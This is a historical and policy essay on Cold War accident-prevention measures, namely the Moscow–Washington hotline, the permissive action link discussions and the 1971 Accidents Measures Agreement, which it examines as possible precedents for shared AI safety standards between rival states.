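# Cold War accident-prevention agreements as precedents for shared AI safety standards

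## Mutual nuclear vulnerability and the purpose of accident-prevention agreements

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Between 1961 and 1972, the two governments worked out a few arrangements to stop an accident, a rogue act or a misread radar screen from starting a war that neither had chosen. They opened a direct communications link, promised to tell each other about nuclear mishaps and agreed on rules for encounters between their warships. They also discussed locks that would prevent anyone from firing a weapon without permission. These measures did not remove any warheads. Some writers on AI policy now treat them as a model for the United States and China, and the comparison depends on why two enemies wanted them.

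### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability when its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still retaliate. States maintain this capability by keeping missiles in hardened silos, submarines at sea and bombers in the air. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967), then US secretary of defense, called the American version "assured destruction", meaning a reliable ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike.

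By his figures, the United States had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 656 more launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. Four hundred of those weapons, delivered on the Soviet Union, would kill over a third of its population and destroy half its industry. A Soviet attack could therefore destroy four in five of the alert weapons and leave enough to cause that damage, provided the surviving weapons got through.

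The opposite of this position is a first-strike capability, by which McNamara meant the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not just to shoot first. He said Moscow did not have this capability and that neither Moscow nor Washington could get it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), an internal digest of McNamara's statements, records his view that a "full first strike force" was unattainable. He did not think the United States could keep its own deaths below some tens of millions, even if it struck first and however large its forces were.

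Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, compared this condition to an exchange of hostages. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a later book on the arms race, dates the end of any usable nuclear superiority to around 1960.

### Why a deterred rival's accidents still matter

Even when a nuclear attack would be suicidal, a rival's mishaps endanger both sides. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a speech at the University of Michigan, McNamara (1962) argued that no country could rationally start a nuclear war, but that one might still start because governments often misunderstand the facts and misjudge how others will interpret their actions.

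Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, explained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that an accident can lead to war only by triggering a decision. Ordinarily, a leader compares attacking with staying at peace, and the threat of retaliation makes attacking look terrible. After an unexplained explosion, he may instead be comparing attacking now with being attacked in ten minutes. The threat of retaliation then deters him much less, because he expects to suffer a war either way. The enemy's ability to strike first, which might be expected to make him cautious, even becomes a reason to hurry.

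A little arithmetic makes the point plainer. Suppose the leader puts the probability that an attack is really under way at *p*. Let *F* be his country's loss if it strikes first and *S* the larger loss if the enemy does, and count peace as no loss at all. Striking costs *F* for certain. Waiting costs *S* with probability *p*, or *pS* on average. Striking looks like the smaller loss only when

*p* > *F*/*S*.

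If striking first would spare the country a tenth of the damage, the leader has to be more than 90% sure that the attack is real, but only 50% sure if it would spare half. An accident or false alarm makes him more certain of an attack, and vulnerable forces lower the certainty he needs to strike, so a crisis is most dangerous when both happen.

This is why McNamara thought better-protected Soviet missiles were not necessarily bad news. The Joint Chiefs' digest quotes him as saying that in a crisis there would be "less pressure on them to carry out a preemptive strike". Schelling made the same argument about American forces. A country whose weapons can survive an attack can take a few minutes to find out what happened, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to act hastily too. He distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air constantly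 might well produce more crashes, but it might also make war less likely, since a commander whose bombers are safely aloft need not act on the first ambiguous radar return.

Secure forces do not solve the problem, because a deterrent has to be ready to fire, and readiness works against safety. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command and control, found that measures to allow fast deliberate use competed with measures to prevent accidental or unauthorised use, especially in a crisis. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, applies his finding to nuclear rivalries in general. A 1959 study by Sandia Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, had already called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Neither government could bring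 its own accident rate to zero while keeping its forces useful, so each had to live with some risk from the other's forces.

The remaining option was to influence how the other side would interpret an accident. Schelling suggested that a government tell its enemy an accident had occurred, ask it to take no action until the situation was clear, and say that it did not think the enemy was to blame. He also worried about how two sides on high alert would stand down. Whichever side relaxed first would be exposed, so they would need a quick way to agree to relax together. All of this requires a communication channel, and preferably some thought beforehand about what to say over it.

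### Accidental, unauthorized and inadvertent use

President Kennedy told the United Nations in September 1961 that war could come "by accident or miscalculation or by madness" (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). These three causes correspond roughly to three kinds of unintended nuclear use.

Accidental use means a weapon detonating through malfunction or mishap. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. According to Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026), the plane had been circling the base's early-warning radar so that, if communications with the station failed, the crew could report whether the cause was a technical fault or a war. There was no nuclear explosion, but one near the station could have destroyed both the radar and the plane meant to report on it, and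 Washington might easily have mistaken the blast for the start of a Soviet attack. An accidental detonation was plausible. In 1961, another B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) discusses a government expert's review, which found that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

Unauthorized use is use without a lawful order. Schelling took his example from Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, in which an American bomber general believes that war is inevitable and commits his country to an attack so that the war starts on favorable terms. Soviet leaders would see real bombers coming and have no particular reason to believe that the president had not sent them. A similar but smaller incident, without nuclear weapons, occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when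 a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, credits that incident with convincing Kennedy that the confrontation had become too dangerous to continue.

Inadvertent use occurs when a leader lawfully orders the use of working weapons because of a false belief. Soviet leaders had hinted publicly that seagulls or meteors could look like aircraft or missiles on radar. A president with vulnerable missiles and fifteen minutes' warning would have to either launch them in response to what might be a flock of birds or wait and risk losing them in an attack.

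Schelling and his contemporaries often used "accidental war" for all of these, while *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019) lists doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental pathways, with no separate heading for a launch ordered in error. Such launches are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Better switches and stricter locks act on the weapon and the people around it, but they don't help a leader facing a false alarm. A message from the other government might help, and one might also help after a real accident, when the government that detected it has to decide what it has just seen.

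### Schelling and Halperin's argument

Schelling and Morton Halperin, a foreign-policy scholar, made the general case in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), starts from the claim that the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

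Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains why the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union shared interests was not obvious at the time. Memories of McCarthyism were still fresh, and talk of common interests with Moscow could look like softness on communism. Schelling and Halperin argued that the two sides shared interests even in military policy, where most people assumed that one side's gain had to be the other's loss. Arms control could therefore be compatible with a sound defence policy, since a general who wanted his own country to survive had reason to care whether the enemy's warning system worked.

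Jervis accepts much of this but thinks the theory concentrates on the wrong danger. He argues that states go to war over territory, dominance and ideology, and that it is hard to find even one war that both sides would have called off immediately after it began. He also objects to the assumption in the arithmetic above that a state loses nothing by staying at peace. A government that expects to lose ground in peacetime needs less certainty before it strikes. On his account, two states with well-protected arsenals can still go to war if their political relations are bad, and vulnerable arsenals are tolerable when relations are good.

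The historical record is weaker evidence here than it looks, because almost all of it comes from a time when no leader had to decide within minutes. Jervis grants that when war would be ruinous, it is hard to see how one could start unless someone thinks it is inevitable and prefers to go first. Accident prevention addresses that situation. His objection still limits what we should expect from it, because a hotline cannot settle a political dispute such as the one over Berlin.

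Rivals avoid small clashes partly because they fear losing control of them. Schelling and Halperin saw that an agreement that made escalation less likely might make local wars more likely, and they thought this could be a reasonable tradeoff. Jervis goes further, suggesting that leaders who felt quite safe from accidents might take bigger risks.

### Agreements that leave forces alone

Arms control in Schelling and Halperin's broad sense includes treaties that limit forces. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for instance, set equal ceilings on the tanks, artillery and combat aircraft that NATO and Warsaw Pact countries could deploy there. A state that signs such a treaty gives up weapons it could otherwise have, so it will want proof that its rival has done the same.

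Accident-prevention agreements leave each side's weapons in place and govern only communication, notification and conduct. They aim to lower the chance that an accident, unauthorized act or misreading starts a war. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2020), from the Italian foreign-affairs institute IAI, describes the agreements of 1971 and 1972 as closing pathways to accidental nuclear war alongside the growing body of arms-control treaties. Such agreements require less trust than arms-control treaties because a rival who ignores them gains little military strength. But Schelling warned that foreign observers sent to reassure their own government could also help it target the weapons they were watching, or reveal when those weapons were out of action.

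Accident-prevention agreements are one kind of confidence-building measure, meaning any exchange of information or rule of conduct meant to make military behaviour easier to read. Advance notice of a missile test is another. People use the label loosely. For example, Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* gives accident prevention its own heading, but lists the treaty on conventional forces under confidence-building even though that treaty sets ceilings on forces.

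Four cases from the period matter most for the comparison with AI.

| Date | Arrangement | What it asked of the parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–63 | Discussions of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without an enabling code | Nothing binding; the idea was that each side would lock its own weapons |
| June 1963 | Hotline | Keep a direct communications link open between Moscow and Washington |
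| 30 September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Maintain safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use, report dangerous incidents at once, and announce certain missile launches in advance |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Keep ships and aircraft from harassing, endangering or mock-attacking the other side's |

The locks differ from the other items in the table because they are part of the weapon, so advice on how to build one may reveal something about the weapon's design. A government can install a teleprinter or change its orders to ship captains without showing anyone how its weapons work.

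### The question for AI

That difficulty also arises with AI, where proposals range from telephone lines to shared engineering. A shared AI safety standard is a rule, test or technical method that rival states, or developers in them, each apply to their own AI systems. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside what its operators authorized. A standard might serve the same purpose as the lock or the rules at sea, and a promise to report incidents might serve the same purpose as the 1971 agreement. But the Cold War arrangements developed under particular conditions. Each side could destroy the other, and its forces were secure enough that it could wait before using them. One side's accident could draw both into a war, and each could warn or reassure the other without revealing much of importance. How far these precedents apply to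 AI depends on which of those conditions were necessary and which hold between AI rivals.

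## The Moscow–Washington hotline

According to Miller (2020), the hotline agreement of June 1963 was the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments signed it eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which their leaders' letters had travelled too slowly to keep up with events. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history of the link, reports that Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer of about 3,000 words. By the time the White House had a reply ready, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Both leaders then resorted to the media. DW's *Ukraine war* recounts that Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that the Soviet weapons would leave Cuba.

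The 12-hour figure comes from a later retelling, and the technical history doesn't trace it to a cable log. Even so, most of the delay was avoidable. The teletype machines the two governments later installed could send 66 words a minute, so a letter of that length would have taken about 45 minutes to send, plus time for translation.

### From proposal to memorandum

The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban Missile Crisis. Schelling had proposed one in 1958, and in 1960 Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set one up. American diplomats and military officers reportedly disliked the thought of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge.

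By the summer of 1962, both governments had included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account, says nothing came of this because the Soviet proposal was inseparable from the rest of Moscow's disarmament program. On 12 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States circulated a paper listing several measures against accidental war and suggested that governments could adopt them together or one at a time. The two governments could therefore agree on a telegraph line even though they agreed on very little else.

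The two sides signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, Federation of American Scientists copy) in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It commits each government to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own leader. The link is "for use in time of emergency", but the memorandum doesn't define an emergency. The American paper had suggested a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, and had argued against listing every situation in advance. The *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963, American Presidency Project) presented the link as a first step toward reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

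### A teletype link for rivals

The Moscow–Washington hotline was a pair of telegraph circuits with teleprinters at each end, not the red telephone of popular belief. The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, which the operators needed because the cable was sometimes damaged. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

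Text suited the purpose better than speech. A leader on the telephone has to respond immediately, perhaps through an interpreter, and a careless or misheard sentence could do serious damage. A written message gives him time to consult his advisers and gives them an exact wording to examine. Speech also posed a technical problem, because engineers in the 1960s could hardly make voice encryption strong enough for conversations at this level.

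Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side's specialists translated the messages they received. Each leader could therefore choose his words in his own language, and neither had to rely on a rival's translation.

Encryption posed a more awkward problem, because each government wanted a secure line but neither wanted to show the other how it protected its secrets. They settled on one-time tape. Suppose *P* is one binary digit of the message and *K* is the corresponding random digit on a paper tape. The sending machine transmits

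*C* = *P* ⊕ *K*,

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ. The receiving machine has an identical tape and recovers the message by computing *C* ⊕ *K* = *P*. An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 learns only that *P* and *K* differ. Since *K* was equally likely to be 0 or 1, he knows no more about *P* than he did before. This holds as long as the tape is random and nobody uses it twice, so the operators destroyed each tape after use.

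The secrecy depended entirely on the tape, so the machine could be an ordinary commercial product. The governments chose the ETCRRM II, which a Norwegian subsidiary of the American company ITT made in Oslo and sold for about $1,000. Each side prepared the tapes for its own outgoing messages, and its embassy delivered the copies to the other side's terminal. This arrangement kept the several other countries that the cable crossed from reading the traffic, and neither rival learned anything about the other's codes.

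The governments also exchanged four sets of teleprinters free of charge, with tools, manuals and a year's supply of spare parts, though the Soviet Union paid for its cipher machines. Each side's technicians could then repair the foreign equipment themselves, so the United States did not have to admit Soviet technicians to the Pentagon's command center, where the American terminal was located.

The line opened on 30 August 1963. Washington tested it with the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the English alphabet. Moscow sent back a description of the sunset over the city. A newspaper report quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* says the American operators found the Russian test message completely unintelligible.

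Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow sent one every odd hour, so operators would discover a broken cable or faulty printer within a couple of hours, before anyone needed the line in a crisis. They chose poems, short stories and passages about nature or music for the tests, and avoided politics. Because messages arrived regularly, the sound of the printer starting up was no cause for alarm.

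### Satellites, fax and e-mail

The line's most obvious weakness was its dependence on a cable that farmers and builders could cut. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the superpower negotiations on nuclear forces, a special working group looked for improvements. The resulting agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, provided for two satellite circuits, so the link would still work if either was lost. The United States supplied one through the commercial Intelsat system, and the Soviet Union supplied the other through its Molniya satellites.

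The new circuits entered service in January 1978, after years of testing. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, the original circuits stayed in operation until both sides' technical agencies agreed to drop them. The two sides eventually closed the radio link and kept the cable as a backup.

The two governments were similarly cautious about the next upgrade. President Reagan proposed adding fax machines in 1983, and the governments agreed on the details in July 1984. A fax page took 6 to 15 seconds to send and could include a map, a photograph or a handwritten letter. Operators ran the fax machines alongside the teleprinters for several years before switching off the older equipment in 1988. A dedicated computer link replaced the fax in January 2008, with e-mail for the leaders' messages and a chat program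 for the operators.

In January 2020, Russia Matters listed the 1963 memorandum as still in force. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, last updated in September 2023, describes the computer link as the current system. A separate voice line connects the two presidents' offices for routine calls, which may be one reason the legend of the red telephone persists.

### The June 1967 war

Israel attacked Egypt's airfields on the morning of 5 June 1967, starting what became the Six-Day War. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, sent a message to his Soviet counterpart at 5:25 a.m. Washington time, without using the hotline. At 7:59, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived on the hotline. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* calls this the first substantive message since the line opened. Kosygin wanted the fighting to stop and urged Washington to use its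 influence with Israel.

The Americans were not entirely ready, since the line ended at the Pentagon and not at the White House. When McNamara discovered this, he ordered a quick connection between the two. President Johnson's answer, preserved as *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, reached Moscow at 8:59. Johnson promised to use his influence on the parties and to support action in the UN Security Council.

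Even written messages could be misunderstood. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, recalled that the American operators asked the Soviet operators how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's message used that greeting, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them. Thompson's recollections appear in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of declassified documents that also contains many of the messages.

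The next day, Johnson complained about Soviet broadcasts accusing the United States of taking part in the attack, and suggested that Moscow support a resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. In that time, his ambassador at the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which was better for the Americans than the terms they would probably have accepted. Thompson concluded that the Russians had a communications problem. The hotline could not fix it because the problem was between Moscow and New York.

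On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American spy ship, off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet ordered two aircraft carriers to send armed planes to the ship. Anyone watching on radar would have seen American warplanes heading toward Egypt during a war, just when Moscow was accusing Washington in its broadcasts of fighting on Israel's side.

At 11:17, Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that planes from the carrier *Saratoga* were going to investigate, that this was their only purpose, and that he hoped Kosygin would inform the proper parties. The message arrived seven minutes later. By 12:23, Washington had received Kosygin's reply that he had passed the information to Egypt's President Nasser. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that avoiding this kind of misinterpretation was one reason the link existed. Thompson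 also considered this a very successful use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

The other documents make the episode look less dramatic. A State Department official had already telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same explanation at 10:15. The fleet commander's order recalling the planes is timed at 10:40 Washington time, before Johnson's message left. Johnson's explanation was also incomplete, because the pilots had permission to use force, including destroying the attackers, to defend the *Liberty*. The omission may simply reflect the haste of that morning. The hotline added a prompt assurance from one leader to the other, which Kosygin then passed to Cairo.

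The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israel continued to fight in Syria, a Soviet ally.

| Sent, Washington time | From | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Unless Israel stops within hours, Moscow will take action, "including military", which could lead to a clash with the United States |
| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Washington has pressed Israel to stop, and Israel believes that the firing has ended; he hopes Moscow is making similar appeals to Syria |
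| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel is still advancing toward Damascus, and the matter is urgent |
| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Israel denies the advance and accepts UN ceasefire arrangements; has Moscow pressed Syria? |
| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | Fighting continues near the town of Kuneitra; the two leaders should stay in contact |
| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | The military action seems to be ending |

Kosygin's first message took four minutes to arrive and another 13 to reach Johnson in translation. Thompson checked that the Russian original contained the word "military". The advisers worried that a polite answer would look like backing down, but Johnson chose one.

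Johnson also acted outside the hotline. A State Department official went to see the Israeli ambassador to press for a ceasefire. According to Saunders's account of the meeting in *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean. CIA director Richard Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson approved the turn and did not mention it in his messages to Kosygin.

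According to the State Department account on Atomic Archive, the Americans used the line in 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about their fleet movements. That fits the *Liberty* episode, but on 10 June Johnson let Soviet submarines report the week's most significant move instead of explaining it over the line. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* exaggerates in describing the war's 20 messages as mostly about naval manoeuvres. The first exchanges, on 5 and 6 June, were mainly about a ceasefire, and of ten messages from 8 and 10 June, only Johnson's about the *Saratoga* explained a military move.

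### Later uses

There is much less evidence for the hotline's use during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The State Department account and the technical history both report that the governments used it again, but neither gives a message, a time or a document. The technical history also lists uses during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and other crises into the 1980s. It repeats a report that the Americans used the line on the day of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but this conflicts with the Office of the Historian's finding that the first substantive message came in 1967.

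President Carter once sent Leonid Brezhnev a personal message over the line, which the Soviets considered improper. The American paper of 1962 had argued that using the line for other matters would not make it less effective, but the Soviets evidently saw some value in keeping it for emergencies.

In October 2016, President Obama warned Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election. Russia Matters describes this as a use of the hotline, but that is uncertain. The same list includes a separate link between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices set up in 1987 to exchange notifications. Washington and Moscow agreed in 2013 to use that link for information about cyber incidents, so it would have been a natural channel for a warning about hacking. Unless a record of the transmission confirms that the hotline was used, the 2016 warning is weak evidence about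 it. The warning was also an unusual use of a crisis link, because Obama was objecting to Russian conduct rather than explaining a US accident.

### Did the hotline prevent a war?

The 1967 messages show that the hotline worked and that both leaders took it seriously, but they cannot show that war would have followed without it. Both men were trying to avoid a direct clash, diplomats were talking in New York, and the fighting in Syria was already ending. Johnson also got some of his information from the televised proceedings of the Security Council. The safest conclusion is that the hotline gave two leaders who wanted to avoid a war a faster way to explain themselves, and that on 8 June it may have removed one possible cause of a misunderstanding.

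One argument against having such a line at all is that it can carry threats and lies as easily as reassurance. Johnson used it to send Kosygin an explanation on Thursday, and on Saturday Kosygin used it to threaten military action. A direct threat from another leader, with a deadline measured in hours, could increase the pressure on a president to respond in kind.

Without the hotline, the Americans would still have faced the threat, since a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations gave them a similar warning the same day. Over the hotline, Johnson at least received the exact wording, had time to discuss it, and could answer Kosygin within the hour.

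Lies are harder to deal with, but in 1967 neither leader simply accepted what the other told him. Kosygin challenged the report of a ceasefire with his own information from Damascus, and Helms looked for independent news from Syria. A government that expects to use the line again also has a reason to tell the truth. When Undersecretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach asked the Israeli ambassador whether the fighting had really stopped, he warned that if it hadn't, "our credibility with the Russians would suffer".

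The incentive to tell the truth over the hotline is weakest when the stakes are highest. A leader who has just launched a nuclear attack has little reason to care about his credibility the following week, and he would deny the attack as firmly as a leader who had launched nothing. The hotline is therefore more useful for explaining something the other side can see, such as a flight of aircraft that soon turns back, than for proving that a radar warning is false.

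Apparently neither side used the hotline on 9 November 1979, when American air-defense computers wrongly showed a full-scale Soviet nuclear strike. They also did not use it during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that made the Soviets think the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The 1963 memorandum required the two governments to keep the line working and deliver its messages, but did not require them to send any. They first committed to reporting certain nuclear incidents in the Accidents Measures Agreement, which they signed on the same day as the agreement to add satellite links to the hotline.

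## The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement

The Accidents Measures Agreement put into treaty form much of what Schelling had suggested a decade earlier, that if something goes wrong with a nuclear weapon, each side should tell the other before it draws its own conclusions. Several of the promises in its nine short articles are looser than they first appear. The Soviet delegation had initially asked for considerably more.

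### Origins in the strategic arms talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) dealt mainly with long-range missiles and defenses against them. According to the official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the two delegations also discussed accidental war and shared enough concern about it to set up two working groups. One worked on improving the hotline, and the other on what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident.

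In Vienna in April 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, explained what his side wanted. The summary that his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, cabled to Washington appears in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Semenov wanted measures against accidental and unauthorized launches, "taken jointly and individually", and an agreed course of action if such a launch happened anyway. He also wanted to reduce the chance of war through a "provocative attack by a third party". Presumably the Soviets feared being tricked into war. If a nuclear weapon of unknown origin exploded over Leningrad, Soviet leaders would probably suspect the United States first, and a third country that wanted the two to fight might count on that.

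Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile-carrying submarines could patrol. This might have made a stray missile easier to trace, and it might also have kept American submarines away from Soviet shores. The final agreement contains no such limit.

The Americans were willing to discuss accidents but disliked the idea of joint action. According to a declassified document from the National Security Archive (1973), they revised Smith's statement of 12 May 1970 to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems". They also wanted to reaffirm that neither side should feel compelled to rely on launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The final agreement doesn't restrict that practice.

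By early July, Semenov had handed Smith, at a concert, a draft clause on provocative attacks. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought it almost suggested a U.S.-Soviet alliance against the provoker. He raised it on 9 July with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. In Kissinger's record of the meeting, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he distinguished the technical means of notification, which he expected to cause no undue problem, from the political arrangements, which would significantly change postwar international relations.

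Dobrynin answered that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause and that he'd had doubts about it himself. He said Moscow would drop it if Washington preferred an agreement without it. But he also called an agreement on provocative attack the major political fact for the Soviet Union, so Moscow evidently cared more about the idea than the wording.

Kissinger did not reject the idea outright. He said that Nixon had read the clause very carefully and thought such a political matter belonged at a higher level than SALT. When Kissinger proposed private talks on fundamental issues, Dobrynin avoided the subject.

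Neither man named a third power in this exchange, but China is the obvious candidate, since Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. In a related discussion in June 1970, Kissinger reported that the limited agreement Moscow had in mind would restrict missile defenses to protection against third-country attacks. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

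The signed agreement makes no provision for joint action against anyone. Its preamble describes it as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", presumably to reassure China and America's allies. Moscow later obtained a related but much weaker promise in the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973), which requires the two governments to consult each other when a danger of nuclear confrontation arises, including one that involves another country. Either government may do nothing after consulting, and the agreement also protects existing alliance obligations and every country's right to defend itself.

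The accident agreement was ready before the weapons agreements. Kissinger had told Dobrynin that limits on offensive missiles and on missile defenses had to be agreed together, but that condition did not cover accident measures. On 4 August 1971, a directive in the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) authorized Smith to tell the Soviets that Washington would conclude an accident agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT. Nixon chose an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, does not need the Senate's approval, but he wanted to consult allies and Congress before signing. The two governments signed the agreement eight weeks after the directive.

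### What the nine articles require

In Article 1, each government undertakes "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary," its existing arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use. An official summary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists paraphrases this as a pledge to take the measures "each considers necessary", which makes the whole duty seem discretionary. The treaty's wording allows a slightly stricter reading, in which a government may decide what to improve but has firmly promised to keep the safeguards it already has.

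Neither government had to tell the other what its safeguards were, so even a firm promise would have been hard to enforce. The agreement also sets no common technical standard. One side could fit a coded lock to every warhead while the other relied on guards and carefully chosen officers, and both would comply.

Article 2 requires each side to immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident if it involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The 1968 bomber crash near the Thule radar would probably have met both conditions. The 1961 Goldsboro accident is a harder case, because even if a bomb had exploded in North Carolina, officials who knew that their own plane had broken up might have seen no risk of war with Moscow and therefore no duty to report it.

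The side whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to disarm or destroy it before it causes damage. The agreement does not require either side to build missiles that it can destroy in flight.

The duty to notify also applies if a third country's weapon explodes without explanation and creates a risk of nuclear war. The American and Soviet governments would then have to tell each other what they knew of the incident. This provision is about all that survived of Semenov's third-party proposal in the 1971 text.

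Article 3 requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or related communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. It does not require notice of launches that stay within national territory, however far they fly, or that leave it in another direction. The article sets no minimum notice period and does not list details to include, so a government that gave only an hour's warning would have met its literal terms.

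In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. It also allows, but doesn't require, each side to send or request information when that side thinks this would help avert a nuclear war. Article 6 makes the hotline the primary channel for urgent messages and lets the governments send other messages through any channel, including their diplomats.

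The two sides also agreed in Article 7 to consult on implementing or amending the agreement, but only "as mutually agreed", so either could decline a meeting. The last two articles give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature. It has no withdrawal clause.

The agreement has no inspectors, penalties or procedures for settling disputes. If Moscow had concealed an accident with a warhead at a remote base, the agreement would have given Washington no right to visit the site and imposed no penalty if American intelligence found out.

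### An unidentified object on a warning radar

Suppose an American early-warning radar detects an object over the Arctic that matches no known satellite or announced missile test. The Article 3 duty falls on the United States because its own system made the detection. The agreement doesn't say who must first decide whether the detection could create a risk of nuclear war, but it can only be the Americans, since the Soviets may not know about the detection.

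If U.S. officials decide that an unidentified object on radar could create a risk of nuclear war, they must notify Moscow immediately, normally over the hotline. They don't have to disclose the object's speed or course, or which radar found it. They can put bombers on alert while they wait for an answer, and the agreement doesn't explicitly forbid them to retaliate before one arrives.

Moscow's own duties depend on what the object is and what Soviet officials know about it.

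| The object | What Moscow must do | What stays optional |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed Soviet missile launched by accident | Notify Washington at once if it could cause a nuclear war, and make every effort to disarm or destroy it | How much to reveal about the missile or the cause |
| A planned Soviet missile test headed beyond Soviet territory toward the United States | Give notice before the launch | How long before, and in how much detail |
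| A third country's nuclear missile | Notify Washington if Moscow knows of an unexplained incident that meets the conditions of Article 2 | Sharing tracking data, or joining in any response |
| A meteor that only the American radar has seen | Nothing under Article 3 | Replying to the American message |

Even in the last case, Moscow would have every reason to deny launching anything. The Americans would then have to decide whether to believe it, which would be as hard as judging any denial sent over the hotline.

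The threshold in Article 3 is also a problem because a government may see no need to report an object it thinks is probably harmless, and no point in reporting one it thinks is the first missile of an attack. The duty is most useful when officials are worried but still expect an honest explanation. Reporting interference is awkward too, because the government may have to tell the country it suspects of jamming its radars that the jamming has worked.

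Article 3 doesn't clearly cover a warning system that breaks. The false alarm of November 1979 came from computers wrongly showing an attack, not from an object that radar had failed to identify. Article 3 would have been a poor fit unless officials had suspected interference. Article 5 might have applied, but it made a message to Moscow optional.

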